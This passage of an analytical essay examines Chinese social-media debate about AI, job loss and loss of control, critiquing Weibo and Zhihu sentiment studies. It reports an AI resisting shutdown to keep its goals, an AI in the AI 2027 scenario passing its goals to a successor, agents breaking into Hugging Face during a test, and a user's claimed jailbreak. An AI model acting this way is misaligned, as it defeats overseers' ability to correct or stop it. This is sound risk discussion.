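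Others, in 11.3% of the posts, argued that people and machines would divide the work between them. One user wrote in 2018 that AI would gradually take over the repetitive part of teaching but could never replace teachers, because education awakens a pupil's personality and this happens only between people. This is more convincing as a description of good teaching than as a defence of jobs, since a school might still employ fewer teachers if most of their paid hours go on repetitive work.

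The more political users asked who would gain from AI. One user in the Musk and Zuckerberg thread wrote that AI was "absolutely beneficial" to humans as a whole, though not to every individual. The user expected automation to raise productivity and concentrate wealth in fewer hands, and asked whether people who had lost their jobs would see their real income rise at all. Another user warned in 2019 that a few powerful actors could use AI to "squeeze the interests of the majority of people".

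Users often drew on Marxist theory in these discussions. In 2019 somebody asked on Zhihu what use ordinary low-end workers would be to capitalists in the age of AI. One user answered that capitalists need workers as customers as well as employees. If AI eliminates human labour, workers lose their wages and can no longer buy what the machines produce. The user concluded that capitalists would want to hold AI at a level "not too high or too low", where it is useful to them but doesn't destroy their market.

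The user went on to say that without capitalists, everyone would own the means of production and the machines could make enough for all. Wage labour would end, and people would work because they wanted to. Elected managers could run this economy, or AI could run it directly.

The first half of the argument has a gap. Each company saves money by replacing its own workers but depends on other companies' workers to buy its goods. All of them might be better off holding back, but each has a reason to go ahead, so capitalists would need a way to enforce restraint on one another. In the second half, the user was content to let AI manage the economy once its ownership was settled, an outcome the alarmed camp fears. Ownership does not guarantee that the owners can correct or switch off the system that manages their property. This user saw the danger as coming from a class of people and believed that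 removing the class would end it. Similar arguments returned after ChatGPT, when the job losses seemed less hypothetical.

### From carbon to silicon

In 2014, a user answering the thread that asked whether people were afraid of AI wrote that he expected civilisation to move from carbon to silicon. He cited the fragility of the human body and gave a fatalistic reason, that "what should come is always coming". He was thinking of distances in light years and very long times.

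The argument depends on whether people become machines or are replaced by them. Humanity may survive in a new form if people transfer their minds to machines or gradually replace their bodies. If people instead build machines and then die out, something survives, but it is hard to see why someone afraid of AI should find this comforting. In the quoted passage, human beings survive "as civilization", which could mean either. The argument also depends on the successors preserving something people value, and a machine with badly chosen goals might not.

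Mao and Shi-Kupfer class this answer as a neutral view of AI. The label is fair, since the writer neither warned against AI nor simply praised its benefits, but the category is broad. It includes people who thought the technology would stay under human control and at least one who was willing for the human body to disappear.

Some hopeful users had a related idea. About 3.5% of Zhihu posts argued that AI could help societies revise outdated rules and norms. Across the two platforms, many who took this view believed a "new civilization" would replace an inferior old one. Later users have described silicon successors in more technical terms.

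### Learn to program

Only 14.2% of the Zhihu posts included a recommendation, compared with 63.5% of the WeChat articles. That is about 53 posts, so the percentages for particular recommendations are based on small numbers. The most common advice, at 28.3% of the recommendations, was for individuals or humankind to improve themselves and adapt. In 2020, one user gave advice that might help someone's career but would do little about a hostile superintelligence: keep learning, study some programming, and follow Sun Tzu's rule about knowing oneself and one's enemy.

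Laws and standards made up 15.1% of the recommendations on Zhihu and 31.2% on WeChat, where they were the most common recommendation. Only 5.7% of the recommendations on Zhihu, or about three, were for companies to regulate themselves.

Technical solutions were slightly more popular than laws on Zhihu, at 17%. Some users recommended trial and error and constant monitoring for mistakes. In a 2015 thread on the question "Why should AI be kind?", one user argued that designers should build ethics into an AI system from the start, following a particular society's order of priorities. The proposal resembles what researchers now call alignment. It leaves open who would decide a society's priorities and how designers would get a machine to follow them.

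## How did Weibo react to ChatGPT, and how much of the reaction was about danger?

In the first months after ChatGPT's release, Weibo users wrote mostly about what it could do, whose jobs it would take and whether students would cheat with it. Danger to humanity seems to have been a minor subject, but nobody counted such posts directly, and the closest figure, about 0.3%, is too narrow to be conclusive.

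Koetse, in *ChatGPT in China*, reported that many people on Chinese social media also wondered why no Chinese company had developed ChatGPT first. The Chinese search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model for ChatGPT. Weibo users paid Ernie Bot much less attention. Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Last Week with ChatGPT*, counted 145,219 posts about ChatGPT in a little over five months. They found only 25,462 about Ernie Bot in its first 14 months, a comparison they must have added to a later version of the paper. ChatGPT therefore had about 16 times as many posts per month. Its novelty gave it an advantage, since its count stops in May 2023 and Ernie Bot's runs for another year. Even so, the gap is striking given that OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China.

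Tian and colleagues quote posts that give some idea of the mood. One user was glad that AI could not yet write code, because otherwise they would have worried about their job. ChatGPT could already write code, so this user had probably not tried it. Another wrote that teachers had started the new term worried about how to stop students from cheating. A parent reported that a month of using ChatGPT had greatly improved their child's English marks, and another user asked whether it could answer questions during an exam.

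A few of the quoted posts are about danger. One user claimed to have broken ChatGPT's restrictions on unethical answers but refused to explain how, saying the method would endanger the world if bad people used it. This is a fear of misuse, in which the AI does what a person tells it to do. Another user thought AI would take over technical jobs but that people could not completely hand over the fields human survival depends on. This is closer to the alarmed camp's concern, though the user seems confident that people will make that decision themselves. A third post appeared under the hashtag "Will ChatGPT replace humans?", but its author complained that the chatbot talked nonsense and recycled unreliable information.

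### What did Tian and colleagues count?

Tian and colleagues chose the posts they quote to illustrate their categories, so the quotations don't show how common each view was. They used automatic methods to measure that. They collected posts from 49,358 Weibo users that included the hashtag #ChatGPT and a keyword from a list. The posts dated from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 4 May 2023.

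Two general keywords, "AI" and its Chinese equivalent, returned 104,569 posts, or 72% of the total. "Paper" returned 11,341, "education" 9,027, "homework" 6,472, "law" 3,587 and "cheating" 1,707. The list reflects Tian and colleagues' main interest, education. It has no keyword for jobs or loss of control, so the study does not measure how many users wrote about either. The total equals the sum of the keyword counts, so a post containing two keywords may be counted twice.

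A program then labelled each post positive, negative or neutral. It used a multilingual language model adapted to Twitter posts, and the paper reports no test of its accuracy on Weibo. The labels describe a post's tone, not its subject. For example, the user who would not hand over human survival to AI and the one who wanted help in an exam both count as neutral. The neutral majority could therefore include many worried posts, as well as thousands that passed on news without comment.

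Before GPT-4, neutral posts made up 82.7% of the posts about education and 74% of those about AI in general, the two largest subjects for which the paper gives full figures. These figures contradict a statement in the paper's conclusion that the majority has a negative perception of AI.

### Did GPT-4 make Weibo users more positive?

Tian and colleagues compared posts from before and after 15 March 2023, when GPT-4 became available. They conclude that attitudes became more positive as the technology improved.

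| Subject of the posts | Positive, before and after GPT-4 | Negative, before and after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Education in general | 2.3% to 4.4% | 15% to 12.2% |
| Exams and cheating | 2.1% to 5.9% | 41.9% to 23.7% |
| Homework | 4.7% to 17.9% | Hardly any change |
| AI in general | 7.6% to about 9.4% | 18.4% to about 21.3% |
| Law, morals and ethics | 1.3% to 1.2% | No significant change |

The conclusion holds for education but looks wrong for AI in general, which is by far the largest group. The paper's text doesn't give the later shares for that group, so the two figures marked "about" were reconstructed from its chi-square tests. A chi-square test compares the counts in two periods with the counts expected if nothing had changed. For a given number of posts, a bigger change produces a bigger result, so the size of each change can be calculated from the number of posts, the earlier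 shares and the test results, all of which the paper gives.

For AI in general, the test results are 104.79 for positive posts, 270.35 for neutral and 131.25 for negative, which correspond to changes in share of about 1.8, 4.7 and 2.9 percentage points. The paper reports that the neutral share fell, so the positive and negative shares must both have risen, and their combined rise matches the neutral fall. The same calculation reproduces the test results for education, where the paper gives the shares before and after.

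Weibo users writing about AI in general became more opinionated in both directions after GPT-4. The share of negative posts rose by more percentage points, but the share of positive posts started small and grew slightly faster in relative terms. This makes it easier to reconcile Tian and colleagues' findings with a 2024 study by Liu and Lyu. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), Liu and Lyu found that early enthusiasm for ChatGPT in China gradually gave way to concern, partly because of media hype and partly because people thought about the social and ethical consequences.

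Even the improvement in sentiment about education may be partly due to a change in what people posted about. Tian and colleagues suggest that fears about exams eased because users grew familiar with ChatGPT and schools began to use detection tools. But posts with the keyword "cheating" also fell from 1,569 in the first period to 138 in the second, or from about 15 a day to fewer than three. Their share of the exams group fell from 45% before GPT-4 to 9% afterwards. With fewer posts about cheating, the group would probably look less negative even if nobody had changed their mind.

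The users were also mostly different, as only 5,780 posted in both periods, under a quarter of those who posted after GPT-4. The comparison shows how the conversation changed over five months, and the release of GPT-4 was one of several events in that time.

### How many posts were about danger?

The closest keyword to danger in the study is "moral ethics", which returned 333 posts, equal to roughly 0.3% of the number returned by the two AI keywords (104,569). These results come from separate searches and may overlap, so the figure does not mean that 0.3% of the posts about AI were about ethics.

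The keyword count is an even weaker measure of how many posts were about danger. Like the searches for "AI ethics" on Zhihu, the keyword misses fears that users put in plainer words, so a post that said "AI will wipe us out" would count only under "AI". A post about the ethics of plagiarism, however, would be among the 333 even though it has nothing to do with danger to humanity.

Tian and colleagues analysed the ethics posts together with the "law" posts, which were more than ten times as numerous. Positive posts were rarer in this group than in any other. Posts about law rose from about 16 a day to 38 after GPT-4's release. The regulator's draft rules for AI services, published in April 2023, may explain some of the increase. Other posts may have been about lawyers, since OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

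Tian and colleagues also looked at which descriptive words users favoured. In posts about AI in general, "safe" became noticeably more common after GPT-4, which they interpret as possible concern about AI's impact on human intelligence. The Chinese word was presumably 安全, which can also mean "secure". "Danger" was also prominent, but in posts about homework. Because the method kept only adjectives and similar nouns, the verb 失控 ("lose control") could hardly have appeared in the results, however often people used it.

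A reader could settle the question fairly easily by reading a random thousand of the AI posts, as Mao and Shi-Kupfer read their Zhihu posts. If danger to humanity accounted for 0.3% of the posts, about three of the thousand would mention it. The true number is probably higher, because the "Will ChatGPT replace humans?" hashtag alone gave people a reason to discuss something close to it. But the paper's examples and word lists show little sign that danger to humanity was ever a leading subject on Weibo in those months.

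Tian and colleagues searched for discussion of a popular new product, not ethics, so their results don't show that Weibo users were less fearful than the Zhihu users in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's sample.

### Weibo compared with Twitter, Bilibili and Douyin

Weibo users were discussing chatbots long before ChatGPT, and they mostly liked them. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed about a million Weibo and Twitter posts from 2017 to 2023 about voice assistants such as Siri, virtual companions such as Xiaoice, and newer systems. The Chinese posts were generally positive and treated chatbots more as a source of enjoyment, while the American posts were more practical and ambivalent. One possible reason the ChatGPT posts seem less positive is that people find it easier to like a companion than a program that may do their job. The two studies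 also measured emotion differently, which limits the comparison.

*Public emotions on Internet* (2023) compares Weibo, Bilibili and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. The researchers searched for nine AI products and uses, including ChatGPT, Ernie Bot, AI painting and AI music. Their measure depends on both how people responded to a post and the words they used.

They first gave every comment a score between -1 (negative) and 1 (positive), using a Chinese text-analysis library called SnowNLP. They then treated each post and its comments as a cluster, and each comment and its replies as a smaller one. The emotion of a cluster is the product of three numbers:

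- E is the average score of the comments or replies in it.
- D, the density, is the number of responses and likes divided by the number in the busiest cluster.
- T, the trust, is higher when the responses agree with each other and when the author has many followers or the content many reposts.

Suppose the replies to a comment are very negative, averaging -0.8, and trust is 0.5. If this cluster is the busiest, its emotion is -0.4. If it has a twentieth as many responses as the busiest one, its emotion is only -0.02. The researchers intended this because an angry comment that nobody notices has little effect on the general mood. They combined the clusters into a value for each post, then averaged those values across the posts on a topic.

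| Topic | Douyin | Weibo | Bilibili |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | -0.0871 | 0.0048 | 0.0740 |
| AI painting | -0.0304 | 0.0014 | 0.1218 |
| AI music | 0.0433 | 0.0671 | 0.2334 |
| Average of all nine topics | -0.0419 | 0.0268 | 0.1156 |

Douyin was the most negative platform, Weibo was in the middle and Bilibili was the most positive. The order is the same for ChatGPT alone. All the values are close to zero on a scale from -1 to 1, partly because the formula lets one enormously popular post push the value of every other post towards zero.

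Whether Bilibili or Weibo ranks first also depends on the measure. When the researchers counted posts scoring above and below zero, Weibo had a larger share of positive posts than Bilibili on nearly every topic. They attribute this to Bilibili's many neutral posts, some of which score just below zero. Douyin users can safely be called the least friendly of the three groups to these products, but the results don't show that Bilibili users liked AI much more than Weibo users did.

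Weibo's lowest value was for AI painting, which competes with illustrators, and this was the only topic on which it had a much larger share of negative posts than Bilibili. The researchers link the differences between platforms to age and education. In their figures, 80% of Bilibili's users have at least a bachelor's degree and about three quarters are 25 or younger, while only 28.6% of Douyin's users have a degree. But three platforms are too few to separate the effects of age, education and other differences, and the figures do not show who wrote the negative posts.

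The study found that popular posts on Weibo almost always provoked strong feelings in one direction, while on Bilibili and Douyin a post that drew a mild or mixed response could still reach a large audience. The researchers think this is because Weibo users can add an opinion when they repost something, and their followers see it. So most of the posts in Tian and colleagues' sample can be neutral even though a user who opens Weibo sees mostly enthusiasm and outrage.

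### Cheating, satire and a disputed ratio

*Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) analysed 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Zhang used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together, and a lexicon that links words to emotions. Institutional accounts mostly wrote about complying with the rules. Ordinary users expressed eight emotions, above all satire, outrage and anxiety, and argued about misinformation, plagiarism and who counts as the author of creative work.

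Their best-known campaign used a hashtag that Zhang translates as #AICheating. It drew 2.3 billion views, more than the population of China, so many people must have viewed it more than once. Zhang says the campaign contributed to national reforms of academic integrity in 2024. Officials plausibly noticed a hashtag of this size, and the Education Ministry had already responded to online criticism after the Megvii video. But universities had their own reasons to act against AI-written essays, and it is hard to tell from a study of Weibo posts what the reforms would have looked like without the campaign.

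Zhang's abstract also reports that posts with "existential or justice-oriented concerns" received up to 7.3 times more engagement than posts in line with policy. The same sentence gives the average number of likes as 117.95 for verified individuals (Gold V) and 16.09 for verified institutions (Blue V), a ratio that is also about 7.3. The figure may therefore compare types of account, in which case it doesn't show that fear of AI attracts attention.

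This may be a coincidence. The abstract doesn't make clear whether 7.3 compares subjects or accounts. If it compares accounts, it shows only that well-known individuals get more likes than institutions, which is probably true of posts on other topics too. Gold V users also don't represent ordinary users well. If it compares subjects, it still combines fear for humanity's existence with complaints about unfairness. This evidence therefore doesn't show that posts about AI ending humanity are seven times as popular as official ones.

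In December 2023 Weibo users also met an AI system on the platform itself, when a verified account with many followers began commenting on strangers' posts. It turned out to be Weibo's own chatbot, 评论罗伯特 ("Comment Robot"). Some of its comments were funny or kind and others were offensive, according to Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI 'Comment Robot' to boost engagement* (2024). Many users were amused and some were furious. A few complained about the company more than the chatbot, saying Weibo had infringed their privacy by using their data.

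### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek and AI actors

In 2022 and 2023, users were responding to chatbots that answered questions, and most had no Chinese model that they thought comparable. That changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a reported tenth of the cost. Dao Insights' *What do Chinese netizens say about DeepSeek, the "ChatGPT killer" AI?* reports that admirers called the model and the company's papers "gems" because R1 was cheap and open source. The question of why China hadn't built ChatGPT first now bothered users much less.

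Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Weibo's reaction to DeepSeek in *Public attitudes toward DeepSeek on Chinese social media*. According to a summary of the paper by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, they analysed 59,679 posts and found 46.3% positive, 39.6% neutral and 14% negative. Discussion peaked on 27 January 2025, after the release, and again on 19 March, when Weibo added DeepSeek to its own AI search tool. The main themes were the transformation of industry, technological self-reliance and rivalry with the United States. The summary lists concerns about data security, stability, dependence on hardware and geopolitical risk, but not loss of control.

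The DeepSeek posts were far more positive than the ChatGPT posts about AI in general, of which fewer than one in ten were positive. Some of the difference comes from the method, since Lin and colleagues trained a different classifier, which agreed with human readers on 82% of 10,000 posts. National pride probably explains much of the rest. Users who are proud of a Chinese model may still worry about AI in general, but a search for "DeepSeek" will mostly return posts that express the pride.

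By 2026 some of the angriest Weibo posts about AI were about television. In March the Shanghai production company Yaoke Media presented two AI-generated actors, which it planned to promote like human stars. According to *Cancel-Proof* (2026), an article by Ruixin Zhang on Koetse's site, fans of the actors Dilraba Dilmurat and Xiao Zhan protested on Weibo that AI performers in short dramas were using their idols' faces. Yaoke replied that its characters came from massive amounts of online data and copied nobody in particular. The reply made the anger worse, because it suggested that a company could use anybody's face.

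Other users were more welcoming. One admired the AI actresses' make-up and wondered which mascara they used, and many viewers thought that human stars who acted poorly deserved the competition. The threat was immediate for people in the industry. The short-drama actress Zhou Ye said her pay had fallen by half since AI productions flooded the market. The screenwriter Wang Hailin wrote on Weibo that AI actors in AI dramas with AI audiences would make "a perfect closed loop", and added a thumbs-up. His post seems sarcastic, but a sentiment classifier might well count it as positive.

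## Why do some users think AI could escape human control?

Chinese writers who take loss of control seriously give two main reasons. Some argue that the companies and governments building AI are in a race that none of them feels able to leave. Others argue that developers do not fully understand their systems, which may come to resist correction. The first argument appears on Weibo. The fullest versions of the second come from bloggers and essayists on other sites, so they are only indirect evidence of what users of the three platforms believe.

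### Why doesn't anyone slow down?

On 4 April 2025, less than a day after *AI 2027* appeared, AI鱼博士 ("Dr AI Fish"), a Weibo account affiliated with Peking University, posted a short, dramatic retelling of it. The account's author presented the scenario as a serious projection from current trends and expert analysis, not as science fiction. The author also mentioned the race between the United States and China, wrote that geopolitical pressure makes it hard to slow down, and called for a deeper public conversation about the future people want.

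AI鱼博士 did not explain how the pressure works. The next day the Juejin blogger 是魔丸啊 did, in a post that only 24 people had viewed two weeks later. In this blogger's summary, competition pushes both countries to cut corners on safety even after they see signs that their AI is misaligned. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a huge advantage over everyone else.
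2. Making it safe takes time, so a competitor that skips this work will get there sooner.
3. No competitor can be sure that the others will stop if it does.
4. Therefore they all keep going, and the first superintelligence will probably be an unsafe one.

The argument depends most on the third premise, because the United States and China could slow down together if they could inspect each other's data centres and trusted what they found. The Zhihu user who in 2019 expected capitalists to keep AI at a middling level overlooked the same problem of whether competitors can trust each other to hold back.

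The first premise also has a problem, because a superintelligence that kills everyone gives its owner no advantage. If all the competitors were certain of that outcome, none of them would want to win. The race therefore depends on competitors who think the danger is real but uncertain. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it builds superintelligence first and at 20% if a careless rival does. It will believe that continuing makes the world safer. The rival may have made the same calculation about the company, and both may be sincere.

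This would explain why some of the people who know AI best keep building it even though they admit it could kill everyone. 观潮 (2026) calls this the most glaring detail of the debate in *别只问AI会不会毁灭人类* ("Don't only ask whether AI will destroy humanity"), an essay on the news site 凤凰网. 观潮 thinks that real forces prevent these people from stopping, and that they are neither lying nor hypocritical. A user who dismisses the danger would take the same behaviour as proof that they don't believe their own warnings.

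Some Chinese accounts made the race look more inevitable than *AI 2027* does. The blogger Liu Wei followed the path where the race continues, stopped at October 2027, and left out the ending in which the American company slows down. Slowing down is one possible reply to the argument, and another is the international treaty to halt the race that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

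The popular science writer 方舟子 (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great will the danger of AI really be?"), recounts that Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief executive and Elon Musk agreed, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. Publicly supporting a slowdown is easy, however, and one company that refuses may be enough to keep the others going.

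It is hard to tell how many Chinese users find the race argument convincing. 新智元 removed every reference to China from the timeline in its article, which also appeared on Sina Finance and the news site The Paper. 柳胖胖 kept a line saying that China would "fully awaken" in mid-2026, and joked that it had surely woken up ahead of schedule, but left out the rivalry between the companies. Writers may have avoided the subject because it was politically sensitive, so these omissions don't mean they rejected the argument.

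AI鱼博士 called the scenario a projection, and two days later the blog 玉米小站 used very similar words, describing a rigorous projection from existing technological trends and expert feedback. Both bloggers were probably repeating how the forecasters describe their own work, so AI鱼博士's claim adds less support than it seems to. A Zhihu user, Arima Kana, had a better reason for taking the scenario seriously, because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had been accurate. But those predictions covered a few years of chatbot development, so their accuracy is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

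### Would there be time to correct a mistake?

If AI systems do most AI research, a flaw in one system could pass to its successors before anyone notices it. 柳胖胖's summary of *AI 2027* shows how little time people might have to notice one. He lists three stages of AI that would speed up AI research by factors of 4, 100 and 2,000. At the third stage, if a safety team spent one week investigating odd behaviour, AI research would advance in that week by the equivalent of 38 years at the old pace.

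柳胖胖 repeated these figures without taking them very seriously. 方舟子, who is best known for exposing academic fraud, argues most directly from self-improvement to loss of control. He thinks that AI could get out of control and cause a major disaster, and that this is becoming more likely. But he wrote in his newsletter on 2 October 2026 that anyone who expects a superintelligence to wipe out humanity has seen too much science fiction. He thinks that present AI is not truly intelligent and that talk of doomsday does not deserve serious attention.

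方舟子's reason is that AI can now write programs, including its own. The big companies want to use this ability to build models that keep making themselves faster, cleverer and more powerful. For now, people still have to supply some of the judgement. If they ever stop, he argues, AI will evolve by itself, as living things do, and may then get out of control.

The comparison with evolution is only partly right, because developers decide which version of a model to keep, usually by testing it, whereas nobody decides which animals survive. AI development would resemble natural evolution if AI also took over that decision, or if the tests rewarded the wrong thing, as the score did in CoastRunners. So the important premise is that people will hand over the judgement they still exercise. This is quite plausible in a race, because a human reviewer would hold up a system that works a hundred times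 faster.

方舟子's two opinions are hard to reconcile. If AI keeps making itself cleverer and more powerful, it is unclear why it would stop short of superintelligence. He may mean that a machine can become powerful without being truly intelligent, which is reasonable, since a virus has no intelligence and can kill millions of people. But in that case, a lack of true intelligence would be no reason to worry less about extinction.

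Liu Wei raised a better objection to the speed of the process in a blog post. He thought that *AI 2027* had neglected limits on energy and data, and he contrasted its dates with more conservative ones from the forecasting site Metaculus, surveys of AI researchers and Huang. An AI doing research might think 2,000 times faster than a person, but it must still wait for electricity, chips and the results of experiments. These limits would give people more time to find mistakes, though people might not use that time well, especially if they were still racing.

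### Does AI have to hate people to resist them?

On 26 July 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI agents would want to survive and to achieve the goals people gave them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*).

In this argument, an AI could "want" to stay on without fearing death or hating anyone. Suppose an agent's only goal is to keep a warehouse stocked. It can't do this if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More money and computing power would also help it keep the shelves full. Staying on and gaining resources would help with nearly any other goal too.

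The writer 马四维 gives a fuller version in a Chinese-language essay about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay is on Substack, an American newsletter site, and has no date, but it refers to an extract from the book that The Atlantic published in September 2025. 马四维 calls the book the most pessimistic argument so far about AI and humanity's future, and denies that its frightening title is a marketing trick. The argument has four steps:

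1. Engineers grow modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line.
2. As a result, nobody really understands what drives such a system, and nobody can control it precisely.
3. A system whose goals differ from human values will tend to collect resources and computing power and to protect its own survival and freedom of action.
4. If it is also much cleverer and faster than people, it will soon push them aside or eliminate them.

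The first step refers to how engineers train a language model. The model begins as billions of more or less random numbers. A program shows it part of a text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this process, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. Engineers do not choose the final numbers, and they cannot tell what most of them do by looking at them. 马四维 compares the model to a foetus growing in a greenhouse of data and computing power, and writes that engineers know how to plant it but not what has grown.

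马四维 supports the second step by pointing out that the heads of leading laboratories admit they can't yet explain how their models work inside, and that users can trick chatbots into breaking their rules. Chatbots also make things up. This is good evidence that the makers don't fully understand or control their models.

It is not evidence for the third step, however, because a chatbot that invents a book title isn't trying to survive or to collect anything. The third step requires a system that has lasting goals and plans how to achieve them. Someone can agree that nobody understands these models and still doubt that training gives them such goals. The blogger on Sina who wrote that language models merely continue a text by probability could object to this step. That objection was stronger when most AI systems only produced text. Companies now also train agents to complete long tasks, and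 the agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a result in a test. ChinaTalk found that some Chinese discussion of the incident was cautious and focused on the threat from such models and how Chinese organisations should respond.

A user can worry about AI without being sure of any of the alarmed camp's three conditions: superior capability, mistaken goals and a failure to correct them in time. Suppose a user gives the first a 50% chance, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 50% if the first two are true. The chance of all three is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the user can still find a 10% risk believable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction by default if anyone builds a superintelligence, which requires near certainty about the later conditions.

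Users may confuse the prediction that AI will kill everyone with the much weaker claim that it might. 方舟子 recounts that a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic predicted that AI would kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that one of the company's safety managers agreed with him but put the probability of extinction at about 10%. 观潮's essay opens with a similar figure, a chance of more than 10% within ten years. According to 观潮, some people asked whether the number was scientific, some accused its source of spreading panic, and others used it to argue for slowing or stopping AI research.

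### Could people just switch it off?

In his Shanghai talk, Hinton also said that AI agents would easily manipulate the people who used them, as an adult manages a three-year-old, so it was unrealistic to think people could turn them off once the agents became cleverer. A year later, after the Hugging Face incident, an official commentary quoted the comparison (浙江宣传 2026, *当AI几乎无所不能，人该如何自处*, "When AI can do almost anything, what should people do?"). The comparison evidently stayed in Chinese public discussion, but ordinary users' reactions to the talk are poorly documented.

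The comparison is strong because an adult rarely needs force to get a knife away from a small child and can promise sweets instead. Similarly, an off switch is useful only if somebody decides to press it, and a clever system could persuade people that nothing is wrong.

But intelligence does not always bring control. Many prisoners are cleverer than their guards but stay in prison because the guards have the keys and follow rules about what they may discuss. An AI system also depends on people for its electricity and hardware, at least at first. Hinton's argument therefore works only if the system can talk to people who have the power to help it and are willing to listen. Companies make this more likely when they give AI agents access to staff, customers and the internet. 方舟子 would object to an earlier step in the argument, because he doesn't accept that present AI is intelligent at all.

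观潮 describes how people could lose control of an AI system even if it isn't smarter than they are and never escapes. Suppose a company uses an AI system to help decide whom to dismiss. The system defines efficiency, selects the records, ranks the employees and gives a manager a list to approve. The manager still signs, but the system has made most of the decision. 观潮 writes that people first lose the ability to say "no" to the system, and that this loss is the hardest to notice.

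The system still does what the company intended, so this isn't loss of control in the strict sense. But it makes an off switch less useful, because staff who have approved such lists for years may fail to recognise a bad one, and the company may no longer know how to work without the system.

观潮's argument is the least speculative of those discussed here, since doctors, students and companies already delegate some of their thinking to AI. The harm it describes is also milder than extinction, because a company that has lost the habit of making decisions can probably relearn it. 观潮 wants people to keep the power to ask why a system framed a question as it did, find out what information it left out, propose options it didn't generate, and refuse or pause it. These are sensible protections against careless delegation, but they would help much less against a system that was deliberately hiding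 information.

### Is AI an enemy or a successor?

观潮 nevertheless rejects the alarmed camp's description of the danger. It argues that both sides of the debate treat AI as separate from humanity. Those who want to speed up development see AI as an untamed thoroughbred, and those who want to slow it down see a beast that may break its chain. The essay counters that AI came from human knowledge and learned from human writing. People have already handed memory to writing, physical work to machines and calculation to chips, and they are now handing some of their perception and judgement to AI. 观潮 concludes that people and AI have already begun to merge and that civilisation cannot go back.

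This account of where AI came from doesn't answer the argument about control, since the program that drove its boat in circles was also an entirely human product. 观潮 partly concedes the point by writing that nobody can rely on control, because nobody can fully predict where a powerful technology will go.

观潮 doesn't welcome the replacement of people either. It warns that merging with AI won't necessarily improve things, and insists that people should keep deciding which goals to pursue and which losses are acceptable, because people, unlike algorithms, have to live with the results, as a patient does after a failed operation.

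The Zhihu user who in 2014 expected civilisation to move from carbon to silicon went much further. People with his view can accept everything the alarmed camp predicts without being alarmed, because they care more about whether civilisation continues than whether human beings do. Clear examples of this view from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The post on Wantsong Blog that calls AI a conscious living being provides one premise for it, since a civilisation of machines that experienced nothing would be a poor continuation of ours. But that premise isn't enough by itself, since few people would want tigers to replace humans even though tigers are conscious living beings too.

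The date also matters, because people can fairly easily stay calm about a successor in the very distant future, which is what the 2014 user had in mind. A forecast for 2027 or the end of the decade concerns its readers and their children.

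## Why do others doubt or dismiss the danger?

Some Chinese users reject forecasts like *AI 2027* because they think a premise is false, and others because they distrust the forecasters. Still others expect AI to become very powerful but fear the companies that will own it more than the AI itself. A Zhihu thread from April 2025 contains most of these objections.

### A Zhihu thread on *AI 2027*

Within a day of the scenario's publication, a Zhihu user asked 如何评价 OpenAI 前研究员的 AI 2027 预测? ("What do you make of the former OpenAI researcher's AI 2027 predictions?"). The thread drew more than 36 answers, 238 followers and 155,480 views. Zhihu selected it as a trending post and had locked it by 7 April, so most answers are probably first reactions. With about 4,000 views per answer, nearly everyone who opened the page left no opinion.

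The people who did answer were well informed. They referred to Hinton, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and they seem to have read the scenario in English.

Hu Yiming accepted that AI might progress quickly but linked the forecast to an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" in OpenAI's circles, roughly the belief that the United States should race for AGI as it once raced for the atomic bomb. Hu also questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard alignment is, though that doubt doesn't necessarily make the future look safer. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will doubt the ending in which nearly everyone dies, but someone who thinks it is very hard should be more worried than the forecasters, because they will doubt the better ending. In that ending, the American company isolates a suspect AI, finds that it was trying to pass its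 own goals on to its successor, and replaces it with more transparent systems.

Zhang Shengwu thought that geopolitical instability and human behaviour could upset both the timeline and the prospects for alignment. This is a fair objection to a forecast that gives dates. A war or a new ban on chip exports could delay superintelligence by years, but the delay would not necessarily make it safer, because the same events could persuade governments to spend more on AI and check it less.

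Cui Simo and Zhao Ling dismissed the forecast *AI 2027* as "semi-science fiction". They have a point about its form, because each vivid detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole story is about 11%. But AI could escape human control in many ways that *AI 2027* does not describe, so a reader can doubt the plot and still take the danger seriously.

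The same users suggested that the forecasters wanted to influence American policy. Critics in the West have made the related charge that the scenario serves OpenAI. A commenter quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027* answers this charge by citing a footnote in which the forecasters deny mixing prediction with recommendation and say they hope their story does not come true. The commenter adds that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety. The critic replies that his leaving shows one serious disagreement with the company, not that he had abandoned its other assumptions.

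The footnote denies only that the forecasters hoped to make the story come true. People who publish a disaster scenario and hope to be wrong presumably want governments to act on it, so Cui and Zhao may well have been right about the motive. But it would be odd to count this motive against the forecast, since anyone who sincerely believed the forecast would also want governments to act.

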